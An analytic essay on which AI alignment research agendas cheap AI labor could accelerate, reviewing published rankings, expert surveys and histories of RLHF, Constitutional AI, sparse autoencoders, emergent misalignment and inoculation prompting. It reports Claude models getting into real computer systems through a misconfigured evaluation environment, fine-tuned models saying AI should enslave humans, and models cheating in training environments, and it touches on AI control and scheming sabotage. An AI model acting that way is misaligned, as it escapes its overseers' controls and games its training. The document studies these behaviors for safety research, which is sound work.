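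Cheap AI labor can partly make up for missing access. Agents can run far more behavioral tests through an API than a human team could, and they can build open models that imitate the problem being studied. Better methods also help. On one auditing benchmark, agents using Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tool could identify what was wrong with a deliberately misaligned model without its training data, though the tool needs the model's weights. The researchers released versions of the tool for popular open models.

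However, labor can't produce the weights of a model that a company keeps private, and more labor could make companies more careful about sharing. In the three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July 2026, Claude models without hacking safeguards got into real computer systems because an outside evaluator's test environment was misconfigured. A company can check how a few evaluators contain its model, but checking hundreds of groups that each want to have many agents work on it would be much harder.

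### Questions that need people

Some questions are about how people respond to AI, so researchers eventually need human participants to answer them. Examples include whether debate helps human judges find the truth, whether a model can talk people into false beliefs, and whether users notice when an AI assistant's confident answer is wrong.

Research on debate shows why theory can't replace such studies. In 2022, Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two turns didn't help people answer hard questions about long texts. Two years later, Akbir Khan and colleagues got a much better result with a different setup, in which two strong language models read a story and argued for different answers to a question about it. The models could quote the story to support their arguments. Human judges, who hadn't read the story, chose the correct answer 88% of the time after a debate,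 compared with 60% when they saw only the question and the two answers.

Khan and colleagues also used weaker language models as judges, and debate raised the models' accuracy from 48% to 76%. The AI judges were less accurate than people but gained the same 28 percentage points, so testing only AI judges would have given the right estimate of the benefit. This is encouraging for simulated participants, but the result covers one type of question, with an answer that anyone who had read the story could check. People and language models may well be misled by different arguments, and debate theorists worry most about human biases.

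In labeling training data, however, AI has already replaced much of the human work. In 2022 Anthropic trained a model to be harmless using an AI's judgments, guided by a written list of principles, instead of human labels of harmful answers. It still used human labels for helpfulness. A 2023 Google study compared human and AI feedback for training a model to summarize text. Human raters preferred the summaries from each method to those of an ordinary fine-tuned model about 70% of the time, and they liked the two equally. Anthropic's recent fix for blackmail continued this shift by using synthetic data for the model that assigns rewards.

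The Google study still needed people to judge the final summaries. Weak-to-strong experiments avoid human labels, so Wen and colleagues' agents didn't have to wait for people to label their data. They could hardly have finished in five days if they had. But the experiment couldn't show whether the winning methods work on labels with human mistakes, which are probably less random than a very small model's.

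Cheap AI labor could either ease or worsen the shortage of human participants' time, depending on how researchers use it. A team needs about 1,200 human judgments per protocol to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference between a debate protocol with 88% accuracy and one with 84%, at the usual 5% significance level. If each judgment takes 20 minutes, that is 400 hours per protocol. If agents invented a hundred protocols, testing them all would take 40,000 hours. If AI judges could first narrow the hundred to five, people would need only 2,000 hours. The screening would miss the protocol that works best for people if AI judges found it unhelpful, so the team would want people to test a few of the rejected protocols too.

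Experts are harder to replace than ordinary participants. A team studying whether AI can mislead biologists needs biologists, who are scarce, busy and expensive. Cheap labor can prepare the materials and analyze the answers, but it can't recruit more biologists.

Language models also make it harder to know whether a person is answering. Veniamin Veselovsky and colleagues estimated in 2023 that 33 to 46% of the crowd workers they hired to summarize text had used a language model. Researchers learn little about how people judge AI arguments if a third of the participants paste the arguments into a chatbot. Supervising participants in person avoids this problem, but each hour of human data then costs more.

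## What do published rankings of the agendas say, and how robust are they?

Few people have tried to rank alignment agendas by how much AI would speed them up. Wehner's model in *Will we get automated alignment research before an AI Takeoff?* is the most detailed attempt. He forecasts the order in which AI will make ten areas of AI research ten times faster, and expects most areas of capabilities research to reach that point before most areas of safety research.

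### Seven factors and ten areas

Wehner scores each area from 1 to 10 on seven factors, with higher scores for areas that are easier to speed up. Feedback quality (how clearly researchers can tell success from failure) and compute versus labor have the largest weights, at 2.5 each. An area scores high on compute versus labor if it needs more people rather than more chips. Insight versus engineering has a weight of 1.5, and task length has a weight of 1, with shorter tasks scoring higher.

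The other three factors have small weights: how much AI companies stand to gain from automating the area (0.5), the risk that a scheming AI would sabotage the work (0.4), and how much published research AI can learn from (0.2). Wehner calculates an area's total by multiplying each score by its weight, adding the results and dividing by 8.6, the sum of the weights.

He based his own ratings on a sample of papers and on AI-written reports about daily work in each area. For the insight factor, he had Claude Haiku 4.5 rate ten papers per area. His ratings make up five eighths of each final score, and ratings from the three chatbots (Claude, Gemini and ChatGPT) make up the rest.

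| Safety area | Insight vs engineering | Feedback | Compute vs labor | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | 7.56 | 3.62 | 7.62 | 5.93 |
| AI control | 6.06 | 4.38 | 8.12 | 5.78 |
| Interpretability | 4.56 | 3.88 | 7.88 | 5.53 |
| Scalable oversight | 5.00 | 3.88 | 6.75 | 4.76 |
| Alignment theory | 1.50 | 1.38 | 10.00 | 4.04 |

The safety areas average 5.21 and the capabilities areas 6.45. Agent scaffolding, the software that lets a model use tools and work through long tasks, has the highest total, 7.35.

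The gaps between the top three safety areas are too small to mean much. One extra point for feedback adds 0.29 to an area's total, enough to move interpretability ahead of control. The gap between those three and alignment theory is larger, but theory's total has a different problem.

### Where theory gets its points

The full calculation for alignment theory, with the factors in the order task length, insight, data, feedback, compute versus labor, scheming and company incentive, is:

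(2.12 × 1.0 + 1.50 × 1.5 + 3.00 × 0.2 + 1.38 × 2.5 + 10.00 × 2.5 + 1.00 × 0.4 + 1.88 × 0.5) / 8.6 = 34.76 / 8.6 = 4.04

Theory gets 25 of its 34.76 points from the compute-versus-labor factor, because theorists need hardly any chips. Without that factor, theory's total falls to 9.76. Dividing by the sum of the other weights, 6.1, gives a weighted average of 1.6.

This happens because the model adds the factors, so a perfect score on one can make up for very low scores on the others. That is hard to defend here, because needing no chips doesn't help if AI can't do the work. A weighted geometric mean of the same scores, which multiplies the factors instead, lowers theory to 2.7. The other four safety areas lose about half a point or less and stay in the same order. Wehner thinks theory is the least likely of the ten areas to speed up soon, and his factor scores support this more strongly than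 his totals do.

### Changing the weights

The comparison between safety and capabilities research depends on the weights, which Wehner says he is quite uncertain about. Recalculating his totals with different weights gives these results:

| Change to the model | Alignment theory | Safety average | Capabilities average |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.04 | 5.21 | 6.45 |
| All seven weights equal | 2.98 | 4.34 | 7.02 |
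| No scheming factor | 4.19 | 5.40 | 6.34 |
| No compute vs labor factor | 1.60 | 4.03 | 7.27 |
| No feedback factor | 5.13 | 5.94 | 6.02 |
| No insight or feedback factor | 6.32 | 6.26 | 5.67 |

Removing the insight and feedback factors reverses the published result, and safety research comes out ahead. Theory rises to 6.32, close to evaluations, control and interpretability. Scalable oversight ranks last of the five.

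That change is extreme, but some people hold roughly the view it represents. If AI systems became good at having ideas and judging results in every field, those two factors would no longer distinguish the areas, and compute would be the main obstacle. Safety research mostly needs less compute. Anyone who expects AI to remain weak at both has more reason to trust the published order.

Feedback matters most, since dropping it alone nearly closes the gap. Wehner would have to raise the weight of compute versus labor from 2.5 to about 5.4 to get the same effect. His forecast that capabilities research will speed up first therefore holds under moderate changes to the weights, as long as his feedback scores are about right.

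Insight and feedback may also overlap. Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026). Fifteen distinguished between coming up with research ideas and carrying them out, and they often expected AI to find coming up with ideas harder. But two thought that AI could easily produce plenty of ideas and would struggle to tell the good ones from the bad. If they are right, a low insight score partly reflects poor feedback, and Wehner's model counts the same weakness twice. Insight and feedback together make up almost half of the model's total weight.

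AI can already do some of this judging. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) describes an early experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would do better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Alignment theory has few benchmarks suitable for such an experiment.

### The missing agenda

Wehner's five safety areas don't include safety training, which Chen and colleagues gave to AI agents and which is the clearest case of a labor-limited agenda. The closest area in Wehner's model is post-training, the later stage of training that shapes an AI's behavior, but Wehner counts it as capabilities research.

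As a rough guess, safety training would have scored about 6.8 in total if it had received his scores for post-training on insight and feedback, and his scores for control on everything else. That is higher than all five safety areas and three of the five capabilities areas. The guess applies only to failures that good benchmarks already measure, because post-training's high feedback score assumes that researchers have a number to improve.

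The choice of areas also makes the comparison somewhat unfair. One reader pointed out that all the capabilities areas belong to the current approach to language models. None covers work like the invention of the transformer, the network design behind today's models, which opened up a new approach and probably took a lot of research taste. Wehner agreed that his forecast would be much less relevant if the most important capabilities advances came from elsewhere. The safety list does include its field's most foundational work. Leaving out theory raises the safety average to 5.50 and closes about a quarter of the gap.

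### Task length and sheer quantity

The most detailed objection from readers was about task length. Capabilities researchers have to measure what their systems can do. Once an AI does well at most tasks that take a week, the obvious way to test an improved version is to give it harder tasks, which take even longer. Researchers then have to speed up the tests or find a quicker proxy. Every capabilities area has this problem except pretraining, which already uses the model's accuracy at predicting text as a proxy, and work that only aims to make training cheaper, which doesn't require measuring new abilities.

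Much alignment research can still use tasks that take minutes or hours. Safety researchers already rely on short proxy tasks because nobody could ever run the natural test, which is to let a model gain enough power to take over.

Wehner was happy to defer to this reader on task length, and the reader later decided that the point was about feedback instead. The point seems right either way, but it doesn't overturn the forecast. If the feedback scores for post-training, data generation and agent scaffolding all fell to the safety areas' average feedback score of 3.4, the overall capabilities average would drop to 5.8. If every capabilities area also got the lowest possible score for task length, that average would drop to 5.3, still slightly above the overall safety average. Together, these large changes would nearly remove the lead of capabilities over safety.

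Another reader, who works on data generation, suggested adding a factor for how useful large amounts of mediocre work are. A large collection of mediocre ideas for improving pretraining is probably worthless. But researchers in AI control can use thousands of examples of an attacker inserting a hidden flaw into code, even if the attacks would fool only amateurs. Wehner liked the suggestion. He thought it would help data generation, control and dangerous capability evaluations but wouldn't change his overall conclusions.

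This factor may matter more than Wehner allowed, because cheap AI labor mainly supplies quantity. Giving it more weight would further separate control and evaluations from theory, where a hundred weak definitions of agency are less useful than one good one. Wehner also acknowledges that he left out how easily researchers can work in parallel, which would probably move the areas in the same direction.

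### A ranking in nearly the opposite order

*Which technical AI safety fields are going to be automated first?*, a 2026 post on the forum LessWrong, ranks ten safety fields. The writer, who was moving into technical AI safety at the time, scored each field out of 5 on feedback quality and on how much AI companies would gain by automating it.

| Rank | Field | Feedback | Incentive |
|---|---|---|---|
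| 1 | Scalable oversight | 3 | 5 |
| 2 | Interpretability | 5 | 4 |
| 3 | AI control | 3 | 4 |
| 4 | Deliberately misaligned models | 4 | 2 |
| 5 | Emergent misalignment | 3 | 3 |
| 6 | Evaluations | 2 | 4 |
| 7 | Technical governance | 3 | 2 |
| 8 | Field building | 1 | 2 |
| 9 | Theoretical alignment | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | Agent foundations | 1 | 1 |

(Emergent misalignment is broad bad behavior that appears after a model trains on something narrow, such as insecure code.)

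Wehner puts evaluations first, followed by control, interpretability and scalable oversight. The LessWrong ranking has these four in reverse order. Theory is near the bottom of both lists, which is their only point of agreement.

Part of the explanation is that the writer was answering a different question: which fields AI companies will automate almost completely, given an AI with superhuman coding and reasoning. Incentives matter a lot for that question. Scalable oversight comes first because companies need it before they can trust automated work in the other fields, so they have good reason to invest in it. But a company can badly need progress in an agenda that still lacks the necessary ideas. The incentive scores are therefore very weak evidence of whether labor or insight is scarce, and Wehner gives incentives only about 6% of his total weight.

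Interpretability's full marks for feedback are more relevant, since Wehner gives it only 3.88 out of 10. The writer who gave full marks was mainly thinking of methods that steer a model by changing its internal activity. Researchers can check these methods by observing how the model then behaves, and an agent could try thousands of settings. But the writer also expected new methods to need human insight. Full marks seem reasonable for improving a steering method, but far too generous for judging whether an explanation of a network is correct. Anthropic's researchers had that problem with their millions of features.

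The two rankings are much closer on the feedback available in evaluations, which gets 2 out of 5 in one and 3.62 out of 10 in the other. Evaluations come first in Wehner's list because he also rates the work as mostly engineering and short of labor, two factors the LessWrong ranking doesn't consider. His category is also narrower, covering only tests for dangerous capabilities. The writer thinks these tests are easier to check than tests of a model's values or tendencies.

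The order of the agendas in the LessWrong ranking deserves very little weight. The writer calls the exercise "pretty rough and hand-wavy" and changed the top entry while writing it. Interpretability originally came first and still has the highest combined score, 9 out of 10 against 8 for scalable oversight. The reasons given for the scores deserve more weight than the order, and they are mostly compatible with Wehner's.

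### Will every field speed up at once?

One commenter on the LessWrong ranking doubted that any such order exists. The commenter argued that AI systems already have enough technical knowledge for every field but lack a general ability to explore open-ended problems, and that once they have it, they will automate all the fields at about the same time. The ranking's writer replied that models will learn some research skills, such as implementation and review, before others, so fields that rely on those skills will go first, but still thought the rest would follow soon after. Wehner also lists a nearly simultaneous speedup as a possibility that would make his ordering less important.

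So far, AI has gained some research skills before others. Chan and colleagues report that an automated pipeline produced a paper that passed peer review at a machine-learning workshop, yet GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete. Chen and colleagues' experiments fit the writer's reply better than the commenter's objection, because agents already did well at safety training while people still had to choose the benchmarks.

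But the delay between fields could be short. Chan and colleagues cite tentative extrapolations in which AI can carry out AI research projects lasting months by mid-2028. If the length of task that AI can handle keeps doubling every 131 days, AI will go from one-week tasks to three-month tasks in about 16 months. If two agendas differed only in this way, AI would be able to do the work of the second little more than a year after the first. That delay could still matter a great deal if capabilities research speeds up during it.

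### One agenda, two estimates

A single score for an agenda can also go out of date quickly. Researchers working on parameter decomposition, for example, try to split a network's weights into simpler parts. In *I underestimated safety research speedups from safe AI*, the interpretability researcher Braun estimated in June 2025 that better tools could bring this work to three to five times its pace of a year earlier, even without any progress in the AI models themselves.

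Braun based the estimate on a close look at how his team spent its time. They trained toy models with many different settings, studied the figures, adjusted the training method and tried again. They had more than 20 possible training objectives to test. Braun thought a fleet of agents could run several rounds of this by themselves, and people would then read the most promising results and decide what to try next. He didn't expect the agents of the time to design good new training methods.

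Two months later, he lowered the estimate to between 1.5 and 2. His team had moved from toy models to real ones, so runs that had taken less than an hour now took more than three, and the results were harder to interpret. The researchers also spent more time thinking about which version of the method made sense. These changes in the team's work were enough to cut the estimate by more than half, even without any change in AI.

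Braun had believed all along that safety research is mainly short of good ideas. His experience shows that an agenda can be short of ideas in the long run and still have months of mostly routine work. Wehner's 4.56 for insight in interpretability averages over many projects at different stages, so it could be reasonable for the field but badly wrong for a particular team.

### What surveys add

Surveys of AI use don't yet show which research agendas benefit most. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026, but the published results aren't split by agenda. The median respondent thought AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable, depending on how METR asked. METR's own staff gave the lowest figures of any group, possibly because they knew about an earlier study in which developers overestimated by 40 percentage points how much time AI saved them. These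 results suggest caution about rankings based on researchers' own impressions, including Braun's.

The closest thing to an expert ranking comes from O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*. Between December 2024 and March 2025, 53 experts rated topics in AI reliability and security. One question asked whether an extra $10 million over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress. Answers ran from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree), with 3 as neutral. Some of the topics match Wehner's safety areas fairly well:

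| Wehner's area, in his order | Related survey topics and average answers |
|---|---|
| Dangerous capability evaluations | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear evaluations 4.33; cyber evaluations 4.25 |
| AI control | Control mechanisms for untrusted models 4.25; monitoring of AI agents 4.22 |
| Interpretability | Validating and applying interpretability methods 4.00; feature and circuit analysis 3.17 |
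| Scalable oversight | Debate 3.50; recursive reward modeling 3.13 |
| Alignment theory | Decision theory and rational agency 3.20; embedded agency 3.09 |

(Recursive reward modeling uses AI assistants to help people judge other AI systems. Embedded agency is the study of agents that are part of the world they reason about.)

The experts' answers closely match Wehner's order, which supports it better than adjusting his weights any further could. Interpretability spans a wide range, with applied work close to evaluations and the study of circuits close to theory. Experts also disagreed more about feature and circuit analysis than about almost any other topic.

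The agreement is encouraging, but only three or four people rated most of the topics in the top two rows (nine rated agent monitoring). With four ratings, one person moving from "agree" to "neutral" changes the average by 0.25. O'Brien and colleagues invited 515 researchers and encouraged participants to rate only topics they knew well, so many were probably rating their own fields.

A $10 million grant pays for chips and human participants as well as researchers, so a high score doesn't show that labor is the scarce input. But five of the 31 respondents who favored work on anticipating dangerous capabilities commented that the main bottleneck was a lack of funding for top talent.

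The survey also didn't ask about AI labor, which can cost far less than the same work by people. Experts rated defenses against jailbreaks and prompt injections 3.25 on average, barely above neutral. A year and a half later, Claude agents improved models' resistance to both on public benchmarks within days.

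## Have past alignment advances come from new ideas or from scaled effort?

Wehner's insight scores and the experts' answers about funding are judgments about future work. For finished work, anyone can look up when an idea first appeared and what it took to get a result from it.

### Four questions to ask of an advance

1. When did the core idea appear?
2. Did someone have it earlier without getting the result?
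3. How much labor and compute came between the idea and the result?
4. Did several groups get there at about the same time?

If an idea was published years before anyone put in the hours or chips it needed, effort was probably the scarce input. If people got the result soon after having the idea, with equipment that many groups already owned, the idea was probably scarce. A long gap can also mean that the idea needed a tool nobody had built yet.

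When two groups find an idea at nearly the same time, it suggests that the idea had become easy to find and that more people looking would have found it sooner. In 1922 William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries, including calculus, that two or more people had made independently. If the rest of a field would need ten years on average to find an idea, with the same chance of success every month, the chance that another group finds it within a month of the first is less than 1%. If the field would need only six months on average, the chance is about 15%. The evidence is weaker when the groups talk to each other, as alignment researchers often do.

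### Learning from human preferences

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes a way to train AI agents on goals that people can recognize but can't easily write as a formula, such as a backflip by a simulated robot. People watched pairs of one- to two-second video clips and chose the better clip in each pair. A reward model learned to predict their choices, and the agent trained to get a high score from that model.

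If the reward model gives two clips total scores of A and B, it predicts that a person will choose the first with probability

e^A / (e^A + e^B)

When A is one point higher than B, this comes to about 73%. The formula follows a statistical model that Bradley and Terry published in 1952.

The wider approach wasn't new either. By 2012, Riad Akrour and colleagues had trained agents on people's comparisons, in small problems where they could describe the reward with hand-written features. Aaron Wilson and colleagues used comparisons of short clips that same year, but with simulated judges. Christiano and colleagues credit both groups and name scaling as their own key contribution. *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* (2019) also describes their work as extending earlier methods to deep reinforcement learning, where a neural network learns by trial and error.

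During the five-year gap, researchers were mostly waiting for deep reinforcement learning, which only began to do well on Atari games in 2013. They weren't short of people to do the labeling. Training an agent on one Atari game took five hours of human judgments, which would cost $36 at the US minimum wage, and about a day on a single graphics chip, which cost about $25. The backflip took 900 comparisons and less than an hour of someone's time.

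They still had to learn many smaller things by experiment. Short clips let them collect about a hundred times as many comparisons as Akrour's group with less than ten times the human effort. They also learned that people had to keep giving feedback throughout training. When people gave all the feedback at the start, one agent learned to avoid losing points at Pong but not to score, and it kept the ball in play indefinitely.

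Progress over the next five years looks much more like scaled effort. In 2019 OpenAI used 60,000 human comparisons to train language models to summarize text. It then hired about 40 contractors to help make GPT-3 follow instructions, as described in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). People preferred answers from a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to answers from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. ChatGPT came out later that year. Researchers added some ideas, such as a penalty for drifting too far from the original model, but a reader of the 2017 paper could have listed most of the work that remained.

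### Constitutional AI

Constitutional AI, which Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published in December 2022, replaced human judgments of harmfulness with an AI's. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticizes its answer in light of a written principle, and rewrites it. Developers fine-tune the model on the rewritten answers. In the second stage, the model compares pairs of new answers according to a principle, and developers use its choices to help train the reward model.

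Most of the parts of Constitutional AI existed before Anthropic published it in December 2022. Christiano and Leike had each proposed in 2018 that AI systems should help people supervise other AI systems. In June 2022 OpenAI researchers published models that wrote critiques of their own summaries, and in September DeepMind presented Sparrow, a chatbot trained to follow 23 written rules, with human raters judging whether it broke them. Anthropic combined these ideas and had the AI apply the written principles in place of human raters. Three labs therefore published closely related work within about six months.

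Constitutional AI seems to have required only modest new labor. Bai and colleagues used 16 principles in each stage, chosen in a fairly ad hoc way, and reused harmful requests that people had written for earlier projects. They also had a working system for training on human feedback, which Anthropic had described in April 2022, and without it the idea would have taken far longer to test.

Constitutional AI also needed models that were good enough at judging answers. On 438 test comparisons, larger models chose the more helpful, honest or harmless answer more often, and they did better when they reasoned step by step first. The largest had 52 billion parameters, and the trend suggested that bigger models would match a reward model trained on human labels. Someone who had tried the method with much weaker models would probably have given up on it.

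AI feedback then spread quickly. Google published a comparison of human and AI feedback within a year, and in December 2024 OpenAI described training models to reason about written safety rules before they answer. Someone with plentiful AI labor in 2022 might well have reached constitutional AI by testing whether a model could do each human step in the existing process, but they would still have had to think of running those tests.

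### From superposition to sparse autoencoders

Much of the labor in interpretability went into an idea that many researchers now doubt. Around 2020, researchers studying the image model InceptionV1 found neurons, called polysemantic, that seemed to respond to several unrelated things. The most famous one responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars.

The leading explanation was superposition, the hypothesis that a network represents more features than it has neurons by giving each feature its own combination of neurons. For example, two neurons can represent three features as directions in a plane, 120 degrees apart. When one feature is active at strength 1, the other two read −0.5, and the network can filter out negative readings. This works well as long as the features are rarely active together, but it makes individual neurons confusing to interpret because each one responds to a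 mixture of features.

If superposition is the cause, researchers have to unmix the neurons before they can understand the network. A natural method is dictionary learning, which neuroscientists were already using in the 1990s. It approximates the activity x of a layer as

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here b is a constant, each d is the direction of one feature, and each f is that feature's activation strength, which is usually zero.

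In September 2022, Anthropic's *Toy Models of Superposition* set out three strategies for dealing with superposition. Bricken, Templeton and colleagues tried all three in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023). They first tried to train models without superposition, but even models with only one neuron active at a time had neurons that responded to more than one feature. They explain why using an example with a single neuron and four equally common features, each predicting a different next word. The average prediction error is about 0.8 if the neuron fires for one feature but falls to 0.7 if it fires for two, so training favors the neuron that fires for two.

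"Towards Monosemanticity" used a sparse autoencoder, a simpler version of dictionary learning, because the standard version had problems. The autoencoder was trained on 8 billion samples of activity from a layer of just 512 neurons, and more data made the features sharper.

Lee Sharkey and colleagues published an interim report on sparse autoencoders in December 2022, and Hoagy Cunningham and colleagues released a similar study a few weeks before Anthropic's. Bricken and colleagues describe this work as independent, but it was a response to the same Anthropic paper. After that paper stated the problem clearly, at least two groups found the same method within about a year.

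After that, labs mostly scaled up the method. Anthropic moved from 512 neurons to one of its commercial models. In 2024, Google DeepMind released more than 400 autoencoders for its open Gemma 2 models, using about 15% of the compute needed to train the 9-billion-parameter version. The startup Goodfire built a product on the method, which it describes in *Understanding and Steering Llama 3 with Sparse Autoencoders*.

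Bushnaq (2024) warned in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a layer's activity with an autoencoder's reconstruction usually made the model much worse at predicting text. The altered model did about as well as one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the compute. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind broadly agreed but noted that converting the loss into compute is difficult. In March 2025 his team gave sparse autoencoders lower priority, partly because simpler methods had done better at detecting harmful requests.

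### The return to neurons

These warnings were about how well autoencoders worked, but in 2026 several researchers questioned whether networks needed unmixing at all. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) reported in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a language model's own neurons were as sparse as autoencoder features, and they used the neurons to trace how models reach an answer.

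Cammarata re-examined the original evidence in October. He and Chris Olah had found the circuit that introduced superposition to the field, in which a car feature seemed to spread into unrelated dog neurons. Cammarata points out that no later part of the network uses that combination, and that to his knowledge nobody has published a second such circuit. He also thinks the neuron for cats and cars was responding to a V shape they share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), a summary of an article in *MIT Technology Review*.

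Cammarata's best evidence is an experiment on InceptionV1, where almost no neurons in the last layer had been easy to interpret. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, with design improvements that have since become standard, and 99 to 100% of that layer's neurons became easy to interpret. In language models, he thinks most of the apparent mixing of concepts comes from neurons that extend what they already do. For example, one neuron learned to detect the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

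In November, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested the premise in another way in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*. Earlier work mostly looked at what makes a neuron fire, while they looked at what it then adds to the model's output. One neuron in a Llama model fires on a question about John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and on one about who wrote the last of the four Gospels. These inputs seem unrelated, but in both cases the neuron makes the model more likely to write "John". They found that neurons contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

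*Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) offers measurements to support Cammarata's essay. When the researchers switched off the weakest 92.2% of neuron activations in a Qwen model, its prediction error rose by only 2.9%. They also had AI agents write short descriptions of neurons, which another model could use to tell, with 95% accuracy, whether a neuron would fire in a given passage or in random text. inneratom-ai notes that the sparsity figures come from only one model.

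The dispute isn't over. According to *Media Monitor*, Chris Potts of Stanford considers Cammarata's essay little more than a hunch, and Nanda finds it interesting but doesn't think it changes the big picture. Jacob Hilton of ARC estimates that researchers understand less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. Tigges and colleagues accept that some neurons really are polysemantic. In *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, Linsefors (2026) takes a middle position. She expects something like superposition in the residual stream, the channel that carries information between layers, but not in the neurons.

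### Labor spent under a doubtful idea

If Cammarata is mostly right, then for about three years much of the field trained autoencoders to untangle something that wasn't very tangled. More labor alone wouldn't have revealed this, because training another autoencoder doesn't test whether autoencoders are needed. It may even have made the premise look safer, since each new group that adopted the method seemed to confirm it.

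The check required fairly few resources. InceptionV1 dates from 2014, and retraining it takes little compute by today's standards. Cammarata spent many months looking at neurons, but that is very little work for a whole field. The field had lacked a reason to look again, and Cammarata admits that the original evidence had convinced him too. Tigges and colleagues do list researchers who kept studying neurons throughout.

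Suppose a field plans to spend 100 researcher-years on a method whose premise has a 20% chance of being false, and a false premise would halve the value of the work. The expected loss is 10 researcher-years. A test that settled the question at the start would be worth nearly that much, provided the field had something equally good to switch to. Cheap AI labor makes the test less expensive to run, but it also makes it easier to put a hundred more agents to work on the existing method without testing its premise.

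Some of the work on autoencoders has been useful. In 2025, OpenAI researchers used one to find a "toxic persona" feature inside models that had become broadly misaligned, and they could increase or reduce the bad behavior by adjusting that feature. Arora and colleagues used neurons for circuit tracing, a task that other researchers had developed largely with learned features. A method can be useful even if the theory behind it is partly wrong, so Cammarata's evidence is a better argument against building ever larger autoencoders than against having built any.

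### Emergent misalignment

Jan Betley and colleagues discovered emergent misalignment without looking for it. In February 2025 they reported that they had fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with security holes, in which the assistant never warned the user. The model then gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of open questions unrelated to code, saying, for instance, that AI should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to these questions.

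Some of the same researchers had been studying whether models can describe habits they picked up in training, and insecure code was one of their test cases. When they asked one of these models about its own alignment, it gave strange answers, which they investigated further. Other researchers were asked before publication what they expected from such an experiment, and they found the result very surprising.

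The experiment used ordinary materials. The code examples came from a dataset Anthropic had published a year earlier, and from August 2024 anyone could pay OpenAI to fine-tune GPT-4o. Many groups could have run the same experiment over the next six months, though few would have thought to ask a coding model about human rights or its wishes for the future. Laurène Vaugrante and colleagues did find something related, reporting in the same month that models trained to deceive people about certain topics also became more toxic in general.

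Follow-up work came quickly, because the experiment was now easy to specify. By June 2025, Edward Turner, Anna Soligo and colleagues had produced the effect with bad medical advice and in models as small as half a billion parameters. In November, Anthropic reported that models that learned to cheat in its own training environments could also become broadly misaligned. Shone and Dunlap have since used models with this kind of misalignment to test whether neurons help auditors find hidden behavior.

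Agents could have done nearly all of the follow-up, and they might have made the discovery too. If every fine-tuned model had been routinely tested on a few hundred questions unrelated to its training, the odd answers would have turned up in a report. A person or agent would then have had to treat them as a finding rather than the result of a broken training run.

### Inoculation prompting

Betley and colleagues had also run a control experiment in which the user asked for insecure code for a computer security class. The code was the same, but the model didn't become broadly misaligned. It had apparently learned something different because the prompt gave an innocent reason for the code.

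Inoculation prompting turns this into a method. When training data contains an unwanted behavior, developers add an instruction requesting that behavior to the training prompts, then leave the instruction out when people use the model. In a harmless example, Daniel Tan and colleagues fine-tuned a model on answers that were all in Spanish and all in capital letters, with the instruction "You always speak in Spanish." Without the instruction, the trained model still wrote in capitals but answered in English. A plausible explanation is that the instruction already accounts for the Spanish, so training does less to change the model's default behavior.

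Tan's team and another led by Nevan Wichers announced their papers together in October 2025, using the same name for the method. They clearly knew about each other by then, so the shared date means little. But two teams had developed the same counterintuitive idea within eight months of the control experiment that suggested it. Tomek Korbak and colleagues had used a related method in 2023, labeling text as good or bad during pretraining and then asking the finished model for the good kind.

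Turning the idea into a result took very little labor or compute, since the change to an ordinary training run was often a single sentence. Anthropic tested the method on its models that had learned to cheat. When it told them during training that cheating was acceptable in that setting, they still cheated, but their broader misalignment fell by 75 to 90%. The company began using the method to train Claude. Of the five advances, this is the clearest case of progress limited by insight. However, a large automated search over training prompts might have found the method, particularly if it had started from Betley and colleagues' control.

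### How much five cases can show

All five advances are famous because they worked or because many people argued about them. The sample therefore omits the years of effort and ideas that people put into defining a correctable agent, as well as ideas that might have worked if anyone had tested them properly. It also favors ideas that experiments could test quickly. None of the five resembles agent foundations, so they are a poor guide to agendas that still lack basic definitions.

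It is also hard to separate an idea from the tools that made it testable. People had the idea of learning from comparisons before deep reinforcement learning was advanced enough to use it. Shone and Dunlap could check what neurons contribute because they had the J-lens, a technique for reading out the concepts a model represents partway through its processing. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) had introduced the J-lens only that July, so researchers in 2023 couldn't have run the same test. By October, *Circuits Updates* (Ayonrinde and Lindsey, 2026) had presented a better version that included an improvement from another group.

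Surprises like emergent misalignment make it even harder to separate the contributions of labor and insight. If one fine-tuning experiment in 300 produces an effect that important, a group that runs 30 a year will on average encounter one every ten years, while agents that run 3,000 a year will encounter ten every year. The extra encounters come from labor, but recognizing the effect still takes some insight, and the agents may miss all ten if they record only the score they were told to improve.

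| Advance | Earlier forms of the idea | Between idea and result | Others at about the same time | What seems to have been scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from human preferences (2017) | By 2012 | Deep reinforcement learning, then about $60 per Atari game | Related methods, but not the same result | A tool at first, then labor and compute |
| Constitutional AI (2022) | In parts, from 2018 | Models able to judge, and an existing training system | OpenAI and DeepMind had related pieces | Capable models, and the idea of combining the parts |
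| Sparse autoencoders (2023) | Dictionary learning in the 1990s, superposition by 2022 | About a year, then heavy scaling | Yes, within weeks | Labor and compute, and later a check of the premise |
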